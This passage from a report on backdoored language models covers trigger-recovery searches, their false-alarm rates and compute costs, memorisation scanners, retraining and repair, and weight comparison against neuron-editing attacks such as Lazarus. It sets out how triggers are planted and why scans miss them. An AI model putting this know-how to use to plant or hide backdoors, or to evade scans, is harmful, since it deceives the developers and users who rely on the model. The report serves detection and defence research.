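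A flag is more likely to be right when poisoned models are more common. If 1 model in 100 on a sharing platform has a length trigger and the platform scans 10,000 models, the search flags about 97 of the 100 poisoned models and about 1,610 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 6% of the flagged models are poisoned. With length alone, the share would be about 1%. A developer with a specific reason to suspect a supplier can trust a flag more. If 1 in 5 of that supplier's models were poisoned, about 60% of the flags would be right.

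The false alarm rate is uncertain because it was estimated from only 80 models. Its 95% interval is about 10% to 26%, so between 4% and 9% of flags on the platform would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%, and confirming that rate would require testing several hundred clean models.

### How much of the trigger it recovers

A recovered phrase is more useful than a flag because the developer can test it directly. Li and colleagues report recovery as fractions such as 26/30. The denominators must count trigger tokens summed over ten models, although Li and colleagues describe them as runs. Each setting had ten models, and the denominators are 30 for the three-token trigger, 20 for "Briefly" (two tokens) and 10 for "seriously" (one token). The table pools the four base models.

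| Trigger | Tokens recovered, with the penalty | Tokens recovered, length alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me seriously", legal | 102 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| "Tell me seriously", news | 110 of 120 | 45 of 120 |
| "seriously", both datasets | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| "Briefly", legal | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The search recovered a smaller share of complete phrases than of tokens. A result of 26/30 means it missed four tokens, so it recovered the whole phrase in six to eight of the ten models. For "Briefly" in the smallest model, 14/20 means four to seven complete recoveries.

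The penalty made no difference for the trigger "seriously", probably because that token alone produces the full effect and scores higher than the open requests. The penalty was essential for "Briefly" because replies to it are about as long as replies to an open request, so a search that scores only length would not favor it over "Expanded".

### What the search costs, and what it would cost on reasoning traces

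Li and colleagues measure compute in single-token scans, which take 7 to 20 minutes each. Their formula gives 51 scans to reach a three-token phrase and another 210 for the ten practice models, for a total of 261 scans, or between 30 and 87 hours on one processor. The formula leaves out the last round, in which the search tries a fourth token that adds too little. Counting that round raises the 51 scans to 91.

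All of these scans used short summaries. Nobody has tested the method on reasoning traces, where the model would have to write a complete trace for every candidate and every test question. If a trace has 5,000 tokens and a summary about 200, each scan would take at least 25 times as long, and the 261 scans would take one to three months on one processor.

A developer could sometimes avoid generating the whole trace. Zhu and colleagues' backdoor makes the model close its trace immediately, so the developer could score a candidate trigger by calculating the probability of the closing marker once. For a backdoor that adds redundant checks, the developer could supply a finished trace and measure how likely the model is to close it there instead of starting a check. Both shortcuts work only if the developer has guessed what the backdoor does.

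The penalty may also cause the search to miss real triggers. It is based on the assumption that an attacker avoids open requests for more text, but Liu and colleagues' triggers are such requests in stilted language. "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations" would probably move a model's internal state in much the same direction as a plain request to check its work, so the penalty would lower the phrase's score. If the trigger is the length of the input, there is no phrase to find.

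### Looking for the trigger in memorised text

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), searches for triggers without trying every token. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for text that recurs in them, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model's attention and output. It works without assumptions about the trigger or the planted behaviour. In six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

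Memorised text is sometimes a poor source of clues about the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a backdoored model write 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise. That theme could be worded in many ways, whereas Liu and colleagues' training data repeated one long passage hundreds of times. A model trained on that data might well reproduce the passage, but it is unclear whether it would also reproduce the trigger.

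Wen and colleagues tried BAIT, a scanner that looks for a suspicious output instead of a trigger, on their input-length backdoor. It failed to detect the backdoor, either finding nothing or returning an unrelated string.

### Why ordinary retraining leaves the trigger working

A natural way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 100 new clean examples, with the same settings they used to implant the trigger. The models' reasoning traces still grew clearly longer as the researchers added copies of the trigger.

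Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough, and fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate dropped to about 40%. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one built from a clean base, so its score on the new task didn't reveal the backdoor. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* concludes that a company can't assume that retraining a purchased model on its own clean data will remove a backdoor.

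Training on the 100 clean examples does little to weaken a rule such as "after TODO, check again", because none of them shows the model what to write after "TODO". The rule therefore does not raise the loss on this data. The loss is already low because a backdoored model gives the ordinary trace a high probability when the trigger is absent, so training has little to correct.

The drop to 40% in Wen and colleagues' test may fit this explanation too. Some news articles are longer than the 64 tokens that set off their backdoor, so the retraining data probably included inputs that met the trigger condition and had an ordinary label. General changes to the weights during retraining could also have contributed to the drop.

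Researchers at Anthropic had reported the same kind of persistence in January 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then gave the models safety training, which is meant to prevent harmful behaviour. According to Microsoft's summary, a range of these training methods failed to remove the backdoors. The explanation is probably similar, since people who don't know a trigger can hardly include it in their training examples.

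Removing a backdoor may be possible without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of unknown backdoors. This method disturbs the model's hidden states during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to respond normally despite the disturbance. To use it against a trigger that lengthens reasoning, the developer would first have to specify excess length as the unwanted behaviour.

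### Retraining with the recovered phrase

Li and colleagues repaired the models by inserting the phrase their search had recovered into the requests in their clean set, leaving the reference summaries unchanged, and fine-tuning lightly on the result. The training data then pairs requests for a short summary that contain the trigger with short summaries. The backdoored model gives these summaries a low probability, so the loss is high and training acts directly on the link between trigger and length.

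Before the repair, the trigger made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long. Afterwards the length ratio was 1.00 to 1.14, compared with 1.00 to 1.06 in clean models. They repaired each model with its own recovered phrase but measured the result with the true trigger. Some of the recovered phrases were incomplete, so an approximate phrase seems to be enough. The small remaining effect doesn't depend on how well the phrase was recovered. The highest ratio, 1.14, was for Gemma3-12B on news, where the search had recovered every token.

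This is a much better result than Yi and colleagues', but the two experiments differ in more than the presence of the trigger. One used 300 examples and summarisers, while the other used 100 examples and reasoning models. A fair test would retrain copies of one poisoned model on the same documents, with and without the trigger phrase. The ratio also doesn't show the actual lengths, so a model that wrote long summaries for every request would also score 1. That is unlikely after training on 150 short summaries, but the average lengths would show whether it happened.

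Li and colleagues give no repair results for "Briefly", the trigger that honest users are most likely to type. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful replies in backdoored models. Similarly, the synonyms "succinctly" and "compactly" had also lengthened summaries. Retraining on "Briefly" alone might not disable its synonyms, so a developer would have to repeat the synonym test after the repair.

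False alarms matter less if the repair takes little effort, because a developer could apply it to every flagged model. But this could harm reasoning models, since fine-tuning on short solutions seems to have damaged even Yi and colleagues' clean controls. The repair examples would need reasoning traces of normal length. A developer could have the model write these traces without the trigger, then add the recovered phrase to the prompts.

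A developer who has the training data can use the recovered phrase to search for poisoned examples, delete them, and fine-tune the original base model again. This is better than either repair because the new model never learns the backdoor, provided the base model is clean and the search finds all the poisoned examples.

### Comparing the weights with the original

A developer can also examine the weights directly, without running any prompts. Microsoft researchers studied this in connection with Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, chose neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer that do almost nothing on ordinary prompts. Each neuron reads the hidden state h and adds this vector to it:

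silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The function silu is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the vector g controls when the neuron is active, and d controls which token it makes more likely. The edit makes the neuron respond to the trigger and promote one token of the attacker's text, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. In an eight-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues edited 7 of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons, and the model produced the attacker's text in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the ordinary ones.

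An edit like this is easy to spot by comparing the suspect model with the original file. If W is an original weight matrix and W′ is the one in the suspect model, then W′ − W is zero except in the rows or columns that belong to the edited neurons. After fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, the difference is generally nonzero everywhere. For the same total size of change, each edited neuron changes about 41 times as much when the change is confined to 7 of 12,000 neurons as when it is spread evenly across all of them.

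Zeng and colleagues recommend such a comparison, but the detection rates they report come from methods that used only the suspect file. One of these, a simple classifier based on the size and direction of the neurons' weights, caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If 1 model in 100 were edited, about 9% of its flags would be correct, little better than the search for length triggers. The training and test sets also contained edits of the same three base models, so the classifier might do worse on other base models.

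They also asked two commercial AI models to inspect each file. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged only 1 of 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on any of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and labeled 41% of them clean.

In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam argues that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't show that a scan would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

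Comparing weights would reveal much less about the length triggers that researchers have built, because they all come from training, which changes the weights broadly whether or not the data contain a trigger. A developer who compared Yi and colleagues' backdoored model with the original DeepSeek-R1 would see that the backdoored model had been fine-tuned, but the clean control would look much the same. The comparison helps if the publisher claims the file is an exact copy of the original, because any difference then contradicts the claim.

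A Lazarus edit could probably plant a trigger that makes the model skip its reasoning. In many models, the marker that ends the reasoning is a single token, so editing one neuron might be enough. Zeng and colleagues tested commands for software agents and didn't try this, but comparing the model's weights with the originals should expose the edit in the same way.
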